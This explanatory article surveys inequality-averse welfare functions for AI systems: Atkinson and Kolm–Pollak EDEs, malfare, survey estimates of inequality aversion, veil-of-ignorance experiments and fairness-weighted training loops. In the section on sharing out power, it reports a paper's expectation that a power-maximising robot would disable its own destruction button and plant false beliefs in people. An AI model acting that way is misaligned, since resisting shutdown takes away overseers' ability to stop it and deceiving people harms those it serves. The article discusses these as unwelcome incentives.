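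A simpler rule of this type averages over a worst-off fraction of the population and ignores everyone else. If that fraction is three quarters, A scores 8 and B scores 9. A ranks higher only if the fraction is above 6/7. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) applied the rule to data from a US job training experiment. Choosing trainees to maximize the average over everyone, or over the bottom 80%, could cause substantial losses for the bottom quarter. Maximizing the average over the bottom 25% or 30% gave results that held up better across a range of objectives.

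The Gini index, which uses rank weights, also has an axiomatic basis. Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, derives the Gini ranking of Lorenz curves from six conditions. Two of them require that blending two Lorenz curves with the same third curve not reverse their ranking, whether the blend averages the curves vertically or horizontally. Because Lorenz curves show only shares, the theorem supports Gini as a measure of inequality but does not establish how to weigh inequality against the average.

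### Giving up common scale: the Kolm–Pollak EDE

Common scale needs a meaningful zero, which hours saved have and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 does not. We could replace the axiom with independence of common shift, which says that adding the same amount to everyone's benefit never changes a ranking:

*W*(*u*) ≤ *W*(*v*) implies *W*(*u* + *c*) ≤ *W*(*v* + *c*)

The derivation runs as before, with *x* + *t* in place of *tx*. This time *f*″/*f*′ has to be constant. If we call it −κ, with κ above zero, *f* is −e^(−κ*u*), which gives

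EDE = −(1/κ) ln[(e^(−κ*u*₁) + … + e^(−κ*u*ₙ)) / *n*]

This is the Kolm–Pollak EDE. For model A at κ = 0.1, the exponentials are 0.202 and 0.670, their average is 0.436, and the EDE is about 8.3.

The two families can disagree when everyone's benefit rises by the same amount. If every user of both models saves another 20 hours, A saves its users 36 and 24 hours, and B saves each of its users 29. Atkinson's EDE at ε = 1 is now higher for A, at 29.4 against 29, because 36 is only one and a half times 24. The Kolm–Pollak EDE is still higher for B, at 29 against 28.3, because the gap between A's users is still 12 hours.

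The drawback is that κ has a unit, here "per hour". If a developer converts the data to eight-hour working days but forgets to convert κ, A scores 1.22 days and B 1.125, which reverses their ranking. To set κ, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, multiply a unit-free ε by the sum of the values divided by the sum of their squares. For model A this factor is 20/272, or 0.074, so κ = 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 1.4. The factor depends on the distribution that the optimiser is trying to find, so they estimate it in advance, solve the problem, and solve it again if the estimate was off. In their tests, a second run was always enough to get very close to the intended ε.

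A less obvious drawback of a fixed aversion to absolute gaps is that it leads to quite extreme verdicts when everyone is doing well. With κ = 0.1, if two halves of a population start out equal and everyone in one half loses 7 hours, no gain to the other half can make up for it, even if everyone started with 100 hours. Under Atkinson's EDE at ε = 1, starting from 100 hours, a gain of just over 7.5 hours for everyone in the other half would make up for the same loss.

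Whether a rule belongs to one family or the other can depend on how we write down the benefit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for AI systems that increases people's power to pursue their goals. They measure a person's power *I* in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of goals the person can attain, so a sure choice between two goals is 1 bit. From axioms much like those above they derive

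*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + … + 2^(−ξ*I*ₙ))

For a fixed population, this ranks distributions of bits just as a Kolm–Pollak EDE does. It also ranks distributions of the number of goals just as Atkinson's EDE does with ε = 1 + ξ, because adding a bit doubles the number of goals. Since ξ is above zero, ε is above 1, and the same kind of ceiling applies. With ξ = 2, if one person loses their last choice between two goals, no increase in the power of three others who also started with 1 bit can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

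A developer who wants rankings to stay the same under both rescaling and shifting must either give up independence or accept the plain average, because the only *f* that belongs to both families is a straight line. The generalized Gini function can meet both conditions because it doesn't satisfy independence. How many of these changes should leave a rule's rankings the same depends on how far benefits can be compared between people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) explains this for the power means.

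### Maximin and its lexical form

Maximin judges a distribution by its worst-off member:

*W*(*u*) = min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

Maximin is the limit of Atkinson's EDE as ε grows, but it is not strictly monotonic. For example, raising the better-off half from 16 to 100 hours leaves model A's score at 4. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Pareto principle, the idea that making people better off is good. Maximin satisfies the weak version, which covers changes in which everyone gains, but not the strong version, which also covers changes in which some people gain and nobody loses.

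The lexical form, leximin, fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. This restores monotonicity and independence but gives up continuity. Leximin ranks A, with 4 and 16 hours, above a model that saves everyone 4 hours. If the second model saves everyone one second more, leximin ranks it above A. No single number can represent such a ranking over all possible benefits, so a developer can't use leximin directly as a training objective.

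The Hammond equity axiom helps explain such extreme priority. As stated in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026), it requires *x* to be at least as good as *y* whenever *y*ⱼ > *x*ⱼ > *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ and everyone else is unaffected. The transfer principle has the same structure but also requires the total to stay constant. Under Hammond equity, a model that saves its users 4.2 and 4.1 hours is at least as good as A, even though one half of the users gives up 11.8 hours so that the other half can gain 0.1. Cousins reaches maximin in a similar way, by requiring that some transfer to a worse-off group is worthwhile however inefficient it is. In terms of the leaky bucket, the judge accepts a transfer even if almost all of it leaks out. Few people would agree to that when asked directly, which is a good reason to treat maximin as a limiting case.

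### Minimising harm is a different problem

Developers often train systems to lower a loss, such as an error rate, and it seems natural to treat benefit as the loss with its sign reversed. Cousins shows that this doesn't work. He defines "malfare" as a measure of a group's overall harm and puts it through the same axioms, with the transfer principle turned round so that evening out harm never increases malfare. The result is again a power mean, but with a power *q* of at least 1:

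malfare = [(*h*₁^*q* + … + *h*ₙ^*q*) / *n*]^(1/*q*)

Powers above 1 give extra weight to the largest harms. At *q* = 2 this is the root mean square.

Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 40% for half of its users and 10% for the other half, while a second has an error rate of 27% for both halves. The average error is 25% for the first and 27% for the second. The root mean square of the error rates is 29.2% for the first and 27% for the second, so a developer who minimises malfare at *q* = 2 picks the second, equal classifier. If accuracy is counted as the benefit instead, the first classifier's accuracies are 60% and 90%, with a geometric mean of 73.5%, and the second's is 73%, so a developer who maximises welfare at ε = 1 picks the first, unequal classifier.

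With any ε above about 1.3, welfare would also rank the equal classifier higher. But if both classifiers' error rates fell to a tenth of their current values, they would be 4% and 1% for the unequal classifier and 2.7% for the equal one. Malfare would rank the classifiers as before, because under the common scale axiom, multiplying every error rate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The accuracies would be 96% and 99% against 97.3%, which are nearly equal in relative terms, so ε would have to exceed about 17.5 for welfare to favour the equal classifier. As systems get more accurate, welfare computed from accuracy with a fixed ε becomes less sensitive to how the remaining errors are distributed across people.

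We could also subtract the error rate from something other than 100%. If benefit means accuracy above the 50% of a coin toss, the first classifier's benefits are 10 and 40 points, with a geometric mean of 20, and the second's geometric mean is 23. The equal classifier now ranks higher at ε = 1. The higher the ceiling we subtract from, the closer the ranking gets to that of the plain average. Losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, have no natural ceiling. Cousins considers only straight-line conversions like these because the average of a curved function of the loss differs from the same function of the average loss, which would distort the estimates.

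Some rival formulas avoid the problem. Horton and colleagues call the relevant condition the mirror property, which requires a rule to rank distributions the same way whether we describe them by a good or by the matching burden. Atkinson's EDE lacks this property, but the Kolm–Pollak EDE has it if the sign of κ is reversed for burdens. At a κ of 0.02 per percentage point, the first classifier's EDE is 27.2% for error rates and 72.8% for accuracies, which add up to 100%, and the equal classifier ranks better by either measure. The generalized Gini function also has the property if the largest weight goes to the largest burden.

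Malfare is also easier to estimate than some kinds of welfare. Suppose a system always succeeds for one group and succeeds 1% of the time for another. If welfare is the geometric mean of the success rates, it is 10%. But a developer who tests 100 conversations from the second group has a 37% chance of seeing no successes and estimating welfare at zero. The error in estimated malfare is never larger than the largest error in any group's estimated harm.

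Cousins tested the approach on census data, training a classifier to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. As *q* rose from 1 to 32, losses on the training data generally rose for white and Asian people and fell for the other racial groups. Black people, who made up 9.6% of the data, benefited first, and Native Americans, who made up just under 1%, benefited mainly at higher *q*. Results on new data also generally improved for the worst-served groups, but the smallest of them gained less than they had on the training data. A high *q* makes the classifier depend heavily on a few hundred people, so it partly learns the peculiarities of that sample.

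## What is being shared out and how much inequality should count

A developer who switches between accuracy and error rates can end up picking a different classifier, even though both measures describe the same classifiers. Income has a unit and a clear zero, and nearly everyone wants more of it. Few quantities a developer can record about an AI system have all three advantages, so most choices about what to measure matter more than the choice between accuracy and error rates.

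Usage is the easiest to record. Suppose 16 and 4 are the hours that model A's users spend talking to it each month, instead of the hours they save. The users who spend 16 hours may find it very helpful, or they may have to keep repeating their questions. More usage can mean less benefit, so a higher EDE of usage isn't clearly an improvement, whatever the value of ε.

Task success has a clear zero, but on a single request a user either succeeds or fails. If the list of benefits contains only ones and zeros, and a share *s* of users succeed, Atkinson's EDE is *s*^(1/(1−ε)) for ε below 1. This ranks models exactly as the average success rate does, whichever ε in that range the developer chooses. For ε of 1 or more, a single failure brings the EDE to zero. A developer who wants the choice of ε to affect how models rank has to calculate each person's success rate over many requests first.

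Satisfaction ratings come closer to what people care about, but they have no natural zero and they depend on expectations. Someone used to poor answers in their own language may give four stars to an answer that an English speaker would give two, and the ratings would then hide the inequality the developer is looking for.

Computing time and other resources are easy to count, and they don't depend on anyone's expectations. But people need different amounts. A blind user may need several times as much computing time as a sighted one to get the same help with a page full of pictures. Amartya Sen made this point about income and proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be. Capabilities are probably the best of these measures in principle, but also the hardest to obtain.

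### Two reasons to give an extra hour less weight

On Dalton's view, the sixteenth hour saved counts for less than the fourth because it does the person less good. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and evidence could in principle settle whether it holds.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is, even if it does that person no more good than it would do anyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who called this the Priority View, stressed that it concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms, whatever others have. A prioritarian can therefore accept the independence axiom and sees nothing good in a model that cuts everyone to 3 hours. Someone who objects to inequality itself has more reason to use rank weights like those of the Gini index.

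The two reasons can apply at once. Suppose that *y* hours saved give a person well-being of *y*^(1−η), with η between 0 and 1, and that we apply Atkinson's function to well-being with an inequality aversion of ε. Each person then contributes

[*y*^(1−η)]^(1−ε) / (1−ε) = *y*^((1−η)(1−ε)) / (1−ε)

Apart from a constant factor, this is Atkinson's function of hours again. The total aversion over hours is

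1 − (1−η)(1−ε) = η + ε − ηε

If η and ε are both 0.5, the total aversion to inequality is 0.75. Model A's users have a well-being of 4 and 2, and model B's users all have 3. The averages are equal, so a utilitarian who accepts this η is indifferent between the models, while anyone who gives priority to the worse off prefers B. At ε = 0.5, A's EDE is a well-being of 2.91, or about 8.5 hours. The total aversion is less than 0.5 + 0.5 because converting hours to well-being already narrows the gap between A's users from 4:1 to 2:1.

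A developer can easily count diminishing marginal utility twice. If the developer asks people which trades they would accept in hours and infers an aversion of 0.75, that figure already includes whatever they believe about diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a colleague then converts the hours to well-being with η = 0.5 but keeps the aversion at 0.75. The total aversion over hours rises to 0.875, and a minute for a 4-hour user counts 3.4 times as much as a minute for a 16-hour user, up from 2.8. Using an aversion of 0.5 on the converted data would keep the total over hours at 0.75.

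The formula fails when η is above 1, where some estimates for income put it. At η = 1.3 the total aversion is 1.3 − 0.3ε, so more concern for the worse off would lower it. This absurd result occurs because the usual formula for well-being gives negative numbers when η is above 1, and Atkinson's function needs positive ones. Adding a constant could make them positive, but that brings back Dalton's problem of where to put zero. The Kolm–Pollak function accepts negative numbers, so it needs no such constant. If well-being is the logarithm of hours, the total aversion over hours is then 1 + κ, for the same reason that Heitzig and Potham's ξ became 1 + ξ.

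### Sharing out power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) built an AI objective of this logarithmic kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a year before they derived one from axioms. They want an AI system to increase people's power to reach their goals without trying to learn what those goals are, because preferences change and can't be uniquely inferred from behaviour.

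For every goal a person might have, the system estimates how likely that person would be to reach it if they tried, allowing for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get *X*, an effective number of options. *X* is 2 for someone who can choose between two certain outcomes, but only 4 × (1/2)², or 1, for someone who can only choose between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all.

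This measure comes closer to capabilities than a count of options would. Suppose a person picks the right option out of two 95% of the time and makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the system would offer this person about 18 options, because beyond that point the extra mistakes reduce the person's power more than the extra options increase it.

To combine people's power at a given moment, the objective uses

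−(1/*X*₁ + … + 1/*X*ₙ)

which ranks distributions of options as Atkinson's EDE does at ε = 2. (The full objective also evens out power over time.) Heitzig and Potham chose this function to protect a person's last choice. If someone with two options loses one, their term falls from −1/2 to −1. Another person who starts with two options can add at most 1/2, however many more they get, so no gain to that one person outweighs the loss. Trades become easier when people have many options. Taking one option from a person is then acceptable if someone with equally many gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

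This protection holds only against gains to one other person. If two others go from two options to five each, their gains add 0.6 to the total, while one person's loss of their last choice subtracts only 0.5. Using a general result from Heitzig and Potham's later, axiomatic paper, we can calculate that ε would have to be about 21 to protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others who also start with two options. At that level the rule is close to maximin and has the same extreme implications.

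In a simulation in the 2025 paper, a locked door blocks a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The simulation involved only one person, so it tested the measure of power but not the inequality aversion. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot would often disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good if it were destroyed. They expect that it might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make their goals harder to reach. Both of these unwelcome incentives come from choosing to maximise power, and adjusting ε is unlikely to remove them.

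### Claims that the list of benefits leaves out

Anyone who raises ε to 21 to protect a single choice is trying to use a welfare function to guarantee a right. We usually think a right holds no matter how many people would gain from violating it, but under Atkinson's function with a finite ε, gains to enough other people can outweigh any loss that leaves the victim with some benefit.

Desert and responsibility raise a similar problem, because the list of benefits leaves them out. Model A's 4-hour users might speak a language that the developer neglected, or they might never have read the instructions. Some might have paid for a service they aren't getting. The list contains the same 16s and 4s in every case, so a welfare function must produce the same result.

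Expensive tastes are a worse problem because inequality aversion can reward them. Suppose a developer divides 20 minutes of computing time between two users to maximise the EDE of their satisfaction. An easily pleased user gets 1 unit of satisfaction per minute. A demanding user, who only likes long answers with elaborate illustrations, gets a quarter of a unit per minute. If *a* is a user's satisfaction per minute, the best split gives each user time in proportion to *a*^((1−ε)/ε).

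| ε | Minutes for the easily pleased user | Minutes for the demanding user | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 16 and 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 and 3.3 |
| Maximin | 4 | 16 | 4 and 4 |

When ε is above 1, the demanding user gets most of the computing time, which seems unfair to the other user. But if the demanding user is blind and needs detailed image descriptions, the same split looks like a reasonable accommodation. The numbers are identical, so no choice of ε can be right in both cases.

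Common proposals for alignment are that AI should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that these proposals give too little guidance when a system deals with many parties, and that they rest on the wrong kind of justification. They think developers owe a justification of an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. Because those people disagree about what is valuable, developers should align the system with principles that come out of a fair process. On this view, a developer can't justify model B to the users who would have saved 16 hours with A simply by pointing to B's higher EDE, because those users can ask who decided that the EDE should settle the matter.

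A related talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting each person's claim in proportion to the claim's strength. This conflicts with symmetry whenever two people benefit equally but have unequal claims, for instance because the developer made a promise to one of them.

Welfarists, who judge outcomes by how well off people are, can answer much of this well by changing what they count. If the developer measures how well each user can carry out ordinary tasks, the measure includes the blind user's extra needs but not the taste for illustrations. Welfarists can also treat rights as limits and maximise the EDE only among policies that respect them. The philosopher John Rawls, who is usually associated with maximin, did something similar. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls guaranteed equal basic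 liberties in one principle and required inequalities to benefit the least advantaged in another.

Requiring that a rule be justifiable to each person also doesn't rule out giving priority to the worse off. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, argues that Scanlon's followers could, and perhaps should, accept a restricted form of prioritarianism. A fair process of the kind Gabriel and Keeling want might also produce a welfare function, since it has to produce some rule for trading one user's benefit against another's.

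This reply defends the welfare function by limiting what it is used for. The developer has to decide which needs count, which rights are fixed and who has a special claim before applying ε. The function can still guide many decisions, such as how long and how technical a chatbot's answers should be, but people could easily disagree more about the earlier questions than about ε.

### Values of ε in surveys and official practice

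Researchers have mostly measured inequality aversion over income. In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) asked students in Australia and Israel the leaky-bucket question. The answers implied an ε well below the values economists usually assume, and a welfare function based on the Gini index generally fitted them better. *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets A Comment* objects that the students couldn't perceive inequality the way either index measures it, and that the design forced them to act as if they liked inequality.

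Later studies give a wide range of values. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. Some of these studies ask people to choose between societies with different distributions of income. Others infer ε from a country's taxes by finding the value that would make those taxes optimal, given that high taxes discourage work. Estimates from taxes and whole income distributions mostly fall between 1 and 2. Estimates from transfers between identified people or countries, as in leaky-bucket surveys or foreign aid, are usually below 1. Del Campo and colleagues found little support for values above 3.

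The foreign aid figures show that a donor can accept a large leak even with a low ε. In the projects reviewed, an average of 79% of the money went missing on the way. Danish aid to education in Zambia lost 94%, but the implied ε is only 0.67 because the gap in consumption between the two countries was so wide. The calculation assumes that donors knew about the leaks and tolerated them. Inferring values from taxes has a similar weakness, because taxes reflect political power as well as moral beliefs. Del Campo and colleagues themselves call it "a heroic assumption" that existing policies show what people think is good.

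They suspect that estimates are lower for direct transfers because people dislike causing an identifiable person a loss. A developer can run into the same effect. Before launch, the developer is choosing between two distributions, and people's answers to questions like that mostly imply an ε above 1, which favours B. Replacing A with B after launch takes 7 hours a month from users who already have them. Questions about taking from one person to give to another produce lower values, some below the 0.5 at which A and B tie. The hours are the same either way, so it's hard to see why the recommended model should depend on the timing.

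Some surveys ask respondents to imagine living in the society they choose, so their answers mix concern for others with fear of ending up poor. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (2004) compared choices under personal risk with choices behind a veil of ignorance and found only a small difference. The subjects were hard to describe with a single ε, however, because they guarded against bad outcomes but also took chances on very good ones.

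Ethical principles can also narrow the range. Del Campo and colleagues discuss the principle that taking some percentage from a richer person and adding the same percentage to a poorer one is always an improvement. Under model A, a 10% change of this kind turns 16 and 4 hours into 14.4 and 4.4. At ε = 1, the EDE falls slightly, from 8 to 7.96. For the principle to hold in general, ε must be above 2.

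The United Nations Development Programme uses ε = 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which covers life expectancy, schooling and income. With ε = 1, the inequality measure uses the geometric mean, which would be zero if even one person had no schooling, so the programme's statisticians add a year to everyone's schooling before they measure the inequality.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, gives officials a formula for weighting gains to different income groups:

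weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

With η set at 1.3, an extra £1,000 for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2,460. Officials must show the unweighted figures too. The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the marginal utility of income falls, and includes no extra priority for the worse off. The number isn't settled even within the Treasury. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for much the same quantity and assumes 1.0, which would make the £1,000 count as £2,000.

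| Source | Value | Share that must arrive if the donor has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and income distributions | Mostly 1 to 2 | 25% to 50% |
| Transfers from an identified donor, including foreign aid | Usually below 1 | More than 50% |
| UN inequality-adjusted index | 1 | 50% |
| UK Treasury, distributional weights | 1.3 | 41% |
| UK Treasury, discounting | 1.0 | 50% |

A developer can't simply apply one of these values to hours saved or satisfaction, because an aversion of 1.5 over income includes the effect of diminishing marginal utility. If η for income is 0.5, the formula for combining the two reasons gives an ε of 2 over well-being. If η is 1.3, diminishing marginal utility alone accounts for most of the 1.5. We therefore learn little from the surveys about how much priority people would give to the worse off when benefits are measured in units of well-being.

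### Choosing a rule behind the veil of ignorance

A developer could instead ask people how an AI system should distribute its help, without telling them which position they will hold, so that self-interest doesn't shape their answers. Rawls proposed this "veil of ignorance" for choosing the principles of a just society and expected people behind it to favour the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea with an AI assistant in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 participants and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who understood the instructions.

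Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four, whose other three members were really computer bots. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would add to some of the harvests. Participants chose whether the assistant's principle would be to help those with the worst fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best ones. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others learned it only afterwards.

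| Study | What was new | Recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Neutral names for the principles | 235 | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the worst-off with and without the veil. In the second study, for example, those odds were 2.6 times as high with the veil. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

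Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain from switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to gain from switching, the figures were 29% and 33%.

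Participants who chose to help the worst-off seem to have cared more about fairness than about risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and somebody who has just helped the worst-off will naturally mention fairness, so the 51% probably overstates how much fairness drove the decision.

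The wording may matter too. In the first four studies, one principle referred to "the players who are most disadvantaged". When the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only the outcomes, the veil no longer had a significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need a verbal description to reason morally about a principle. The description may also have nudged participants, or the sample of 235 may have been too small to detect a weaker effect.

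The studies offered only two principles, so they can't give a value for ε. Someone who chooses to help the worst-off has an ε above a cutoff that depends on the harvest figures, just as someone who prefers B to A has an ε above 0.5. To find a value, a researcher could ask people to choose between model A and each of a series of models that treat everyone equally. A person who finds A exactly as good as 8 hours for everyone has an ε of 1, and a person who finds it as good as 6.4 hours has an ε of 2. LinkedIn has run a choice experiment to set ε.

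### A few policies that cover every ε

If people can't agree on ε, a developer could train several policies and let them compare the results. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) shows how to pick a small "portfolio" of policies that contains a nearly best one for every ε. For any ε from 0 up to maximin, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach at least a fraction α of the highest possible EDE. If A and B are the only models available, B alone is a portfolio with α = 0.9, because in its worst case, ε = 0, its EDE is 9 and A's is 10. A alone has an α of only 0.44, because under maximin its EDE is 4 and B's is 9.

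Their algorithm starts at a high ε and works down. With *N* people or groups and ε above 1, the EDE is at most *N*^(1/(ε−1)) times the lowest benefit. The best policy at ε = 1 + ln *N* / ln(1/α) is therefore good enough for every higher ε too, so the algorithm starts there. For two groups and α = 0.9, this value is about 7.6.

The EDE of any distribution rises or stays the same as ε falls. So if a policy's EDE at ε = 3 is at least α times the best possible EDE at ε = 1, the policy is good enough at every ε in between, and the algorithm doesn't have to check those values separately. The algorithm next looks for a range of ε values that the current policy covers in this way, finds the best policy for the ε where that range ends, and repeats until ε reaches 0.

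The number of policies this takes grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It doesn't depend on the number of people. But all rewards must be above zero, and κ becomes very large if some can be close to zero.

Kim and colleagues ran three tests, and no portfolio had more than ten policies. One test simulated a natural disaster in which aid had to be divided among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. A single policy reached at least 71% of the best EDE at every ε they checked, a portfolio of two reached 90%, and a portfolio of four reached 99.8%. Another test used an Indian health programme that has to decide which mothers should get calls from health workers. There, a single policy reached 92% and a portfolio of two reached 98%.

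Decision-makers can then compare a handful of policies by what each would do for different groups, which is much easier than arguing about an exponent. But finding those policies can take many searches. For the five-policy disaster portfolio, the algorithm had to find the best policy for a given ε 62 times. Kim and colleagues could do this because they searched a fixed set of policies they had already trained, whereas training a large language model 62 times would be extremely expensive. A version of the algorithm that needs fewer searches reached 92% with only two, but did no better with five.

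The guarantee also assumes that the developer can find the best policy for a given ε. In the remaining test, which simulates a taxi that has to serve four routes fairly, a portfolio of eight policies scored 87%, lower than the 97% for a portfolio of three. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and to the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

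## Turning the welfare function into something a system can be trained on

After choosing ε, a developer still has to find a policy with a high EDE. Training improves a policy in small steps, so each step requires knowing how much the EDE rises when one person's benefit rises slightly.

Differentiating the definition of the EDE gives the answer. Suppose only person *i*'s benefit changes. In the equation *f*(EDE) = [*f*(*u*₁) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ)] / *n*, the left side changes by *f*′(EDE) times the change in the EDE, and the right side by *f*′(*u*ᵢ)/*n* times the change in *u*ᵢ. The slope of Atkinson's *f* is *u*^(−ε), so

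∂EDE/∂*u*ᵢ = (1/*n*)(EDE/*u*ᵢ)^ε

This is the weight of person *i*'s benefit in training. At ε = 0 everyone has a weight of 1/*n*, as in the plain average. At higher ε, people below the EDE get more than 1/*n* and people above it get less. For the two halves of model A's users, the weights are:

| ε | Half that saves 16 hours | Half that saves 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
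| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The ratio between the two weights is the exchange rate from the leaky bucket. At ε = 1, training on the EDE therefore accepts a small change that saves each person in the 4-hour half 6 more minutes and each person in the 16-hour half 18 fewer minutes, while training on the average rejects it.

### The training loop

To train on the EDE, a developer repeats four steps:

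1. Run the current policy on a sample of requests and estimate the average benefit of each person or group.
2. Calculate the weights from these estimates.
3. Multiply each person's benefit from an answer by that person's weight, and adjust the policy to make answers with a high total more likely.
4. Start again with the new policy, because the benefits have changed and the old weights are out of date.

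For example, if training moves model A from 16 and 4 hours to 14 and 6, the weights at ε = 1 change from 0.25 and 1 to 0.33 and 0.76.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) use a loop of this kind in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with one batch of data for the weights and a fresh batch for the policy update. An extreme case shows why the fresh batch helps. At ε = 1, a person's weight is inversely proportional to their benefit. If a developer estimated both from the same single conversation, they would cancel, every answer would get the same score, and the system would learn nothing.

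The policy updates also have to be small. Cousins gives an example with two groups, one that always wants answer *a* and one that always wants answer *b*. Whenever the weights are unequal, the best policy gives the group with the larger weight its answer every time. If a developer fully retrained the system after each change of weights, the system would swing between all *a* and all *b*. With small steps, the policy can settle on giving each answer half the time.

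To do that, it must be able to answer the same prompt in different ways. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that policies with some randomness can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that keeping track of who has benefited so far can also help. The paper uses the generalized Gini function instead of a power mean. Its methods train one network that takes the objectives' weights as input, so users can choose a trade-off after training. A similar network for Atkinson's EDE might avoid the dozens of separate searches that a portfolio of policies can require.

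### The same mathematics under other names

Network engineers use Atkinson's function, under the name α-fairness, to divide bandwidth among users. They maximise the sum of *u*^(1−α)/(1−α), where α is Atkinson's ε. This sum ranks policies exactly as the EDE does and gives the same ratio between any two people's weights, but each weight is *u*^(−ε), without the factor EDE^ε. For model A at ε = 2, the weights are 0.004 and 0.06, compared with 0.08 and 1.28 for the EDE. A developer who trains on the sum may therefore have to adjust the size of the training steps whenever ε or the unit of benefit changes.

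*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) adapted α-fairness to federated learning, where many phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Its "q-fair" objective raises each device's loss to the power *q* + 1 before averaging, so a device's weight is proportional to its loss to the power *q*. With *q* = 0 this is the ordinary average loss, and as *q* grows it approaches counting only the device with the highest loss. The objective ranks models in the same order as Cousins's malfare with a power of *q* + 1.

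*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that this family has no good counterpart to ε = 1. Setting *q* = −1 gives a sum of the logarithms of the losses, which can be hard to minimise because it may not be convex. It would also wrongly give the most weight to the devices that already do best, since each device's weight would be 1 divided by its loss.

Tilted risk minimisation uses exponentials instead of powers. For losses *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, it minimises

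(1/*t*) ln[(e^(*th*₁) + … + e^(*th*ₙ)) / *n*]

If we treat each loss as a negative benefit and write κ for *t*, this is the Kolm–Pollak EDE with its sign reversed. The weights always add up to 1, so nobody's weight can exceed 1. For model A's benefits at κ = 0.1 per hour, the Kolm–Pollak weights are 0.23 and 0.77.

### Several agents and shared resources

These objectives are at least several years old, but some work from 2026 adds guarantees about what training on them achieves. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train several AI agents that share an environment but have separate policies and rewards. They train all the agents to raise the same total, the sum of Atkinson's function over the agents' expected rewards. For each action, the method estimates every agent's "advantage", which is how much more reward the agent can expect than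 it usually gets in the same situation. It then divides each advantage by (ν + the agent's expected reward)^ε, where ν is a positive constant, and adds up the results.

The agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each accounts for the changes the others have just made and stays close to its own old policy. Xu and colleagues prove that a round of exact updates never lowers the total, and that the process approaches policies where no agent could raise the total by changing alone. Several agents changing together might still raise it.

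They tested practical versions of the method in two simulations at ε = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The fair methods mostly gave more equal results as ε rose. In Harvest, agents trained with these methods also seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained on the total reward. In CleanUp the advantage was minimal, and a simpler method with ε = 1 and no such guarantees seemed to do better.

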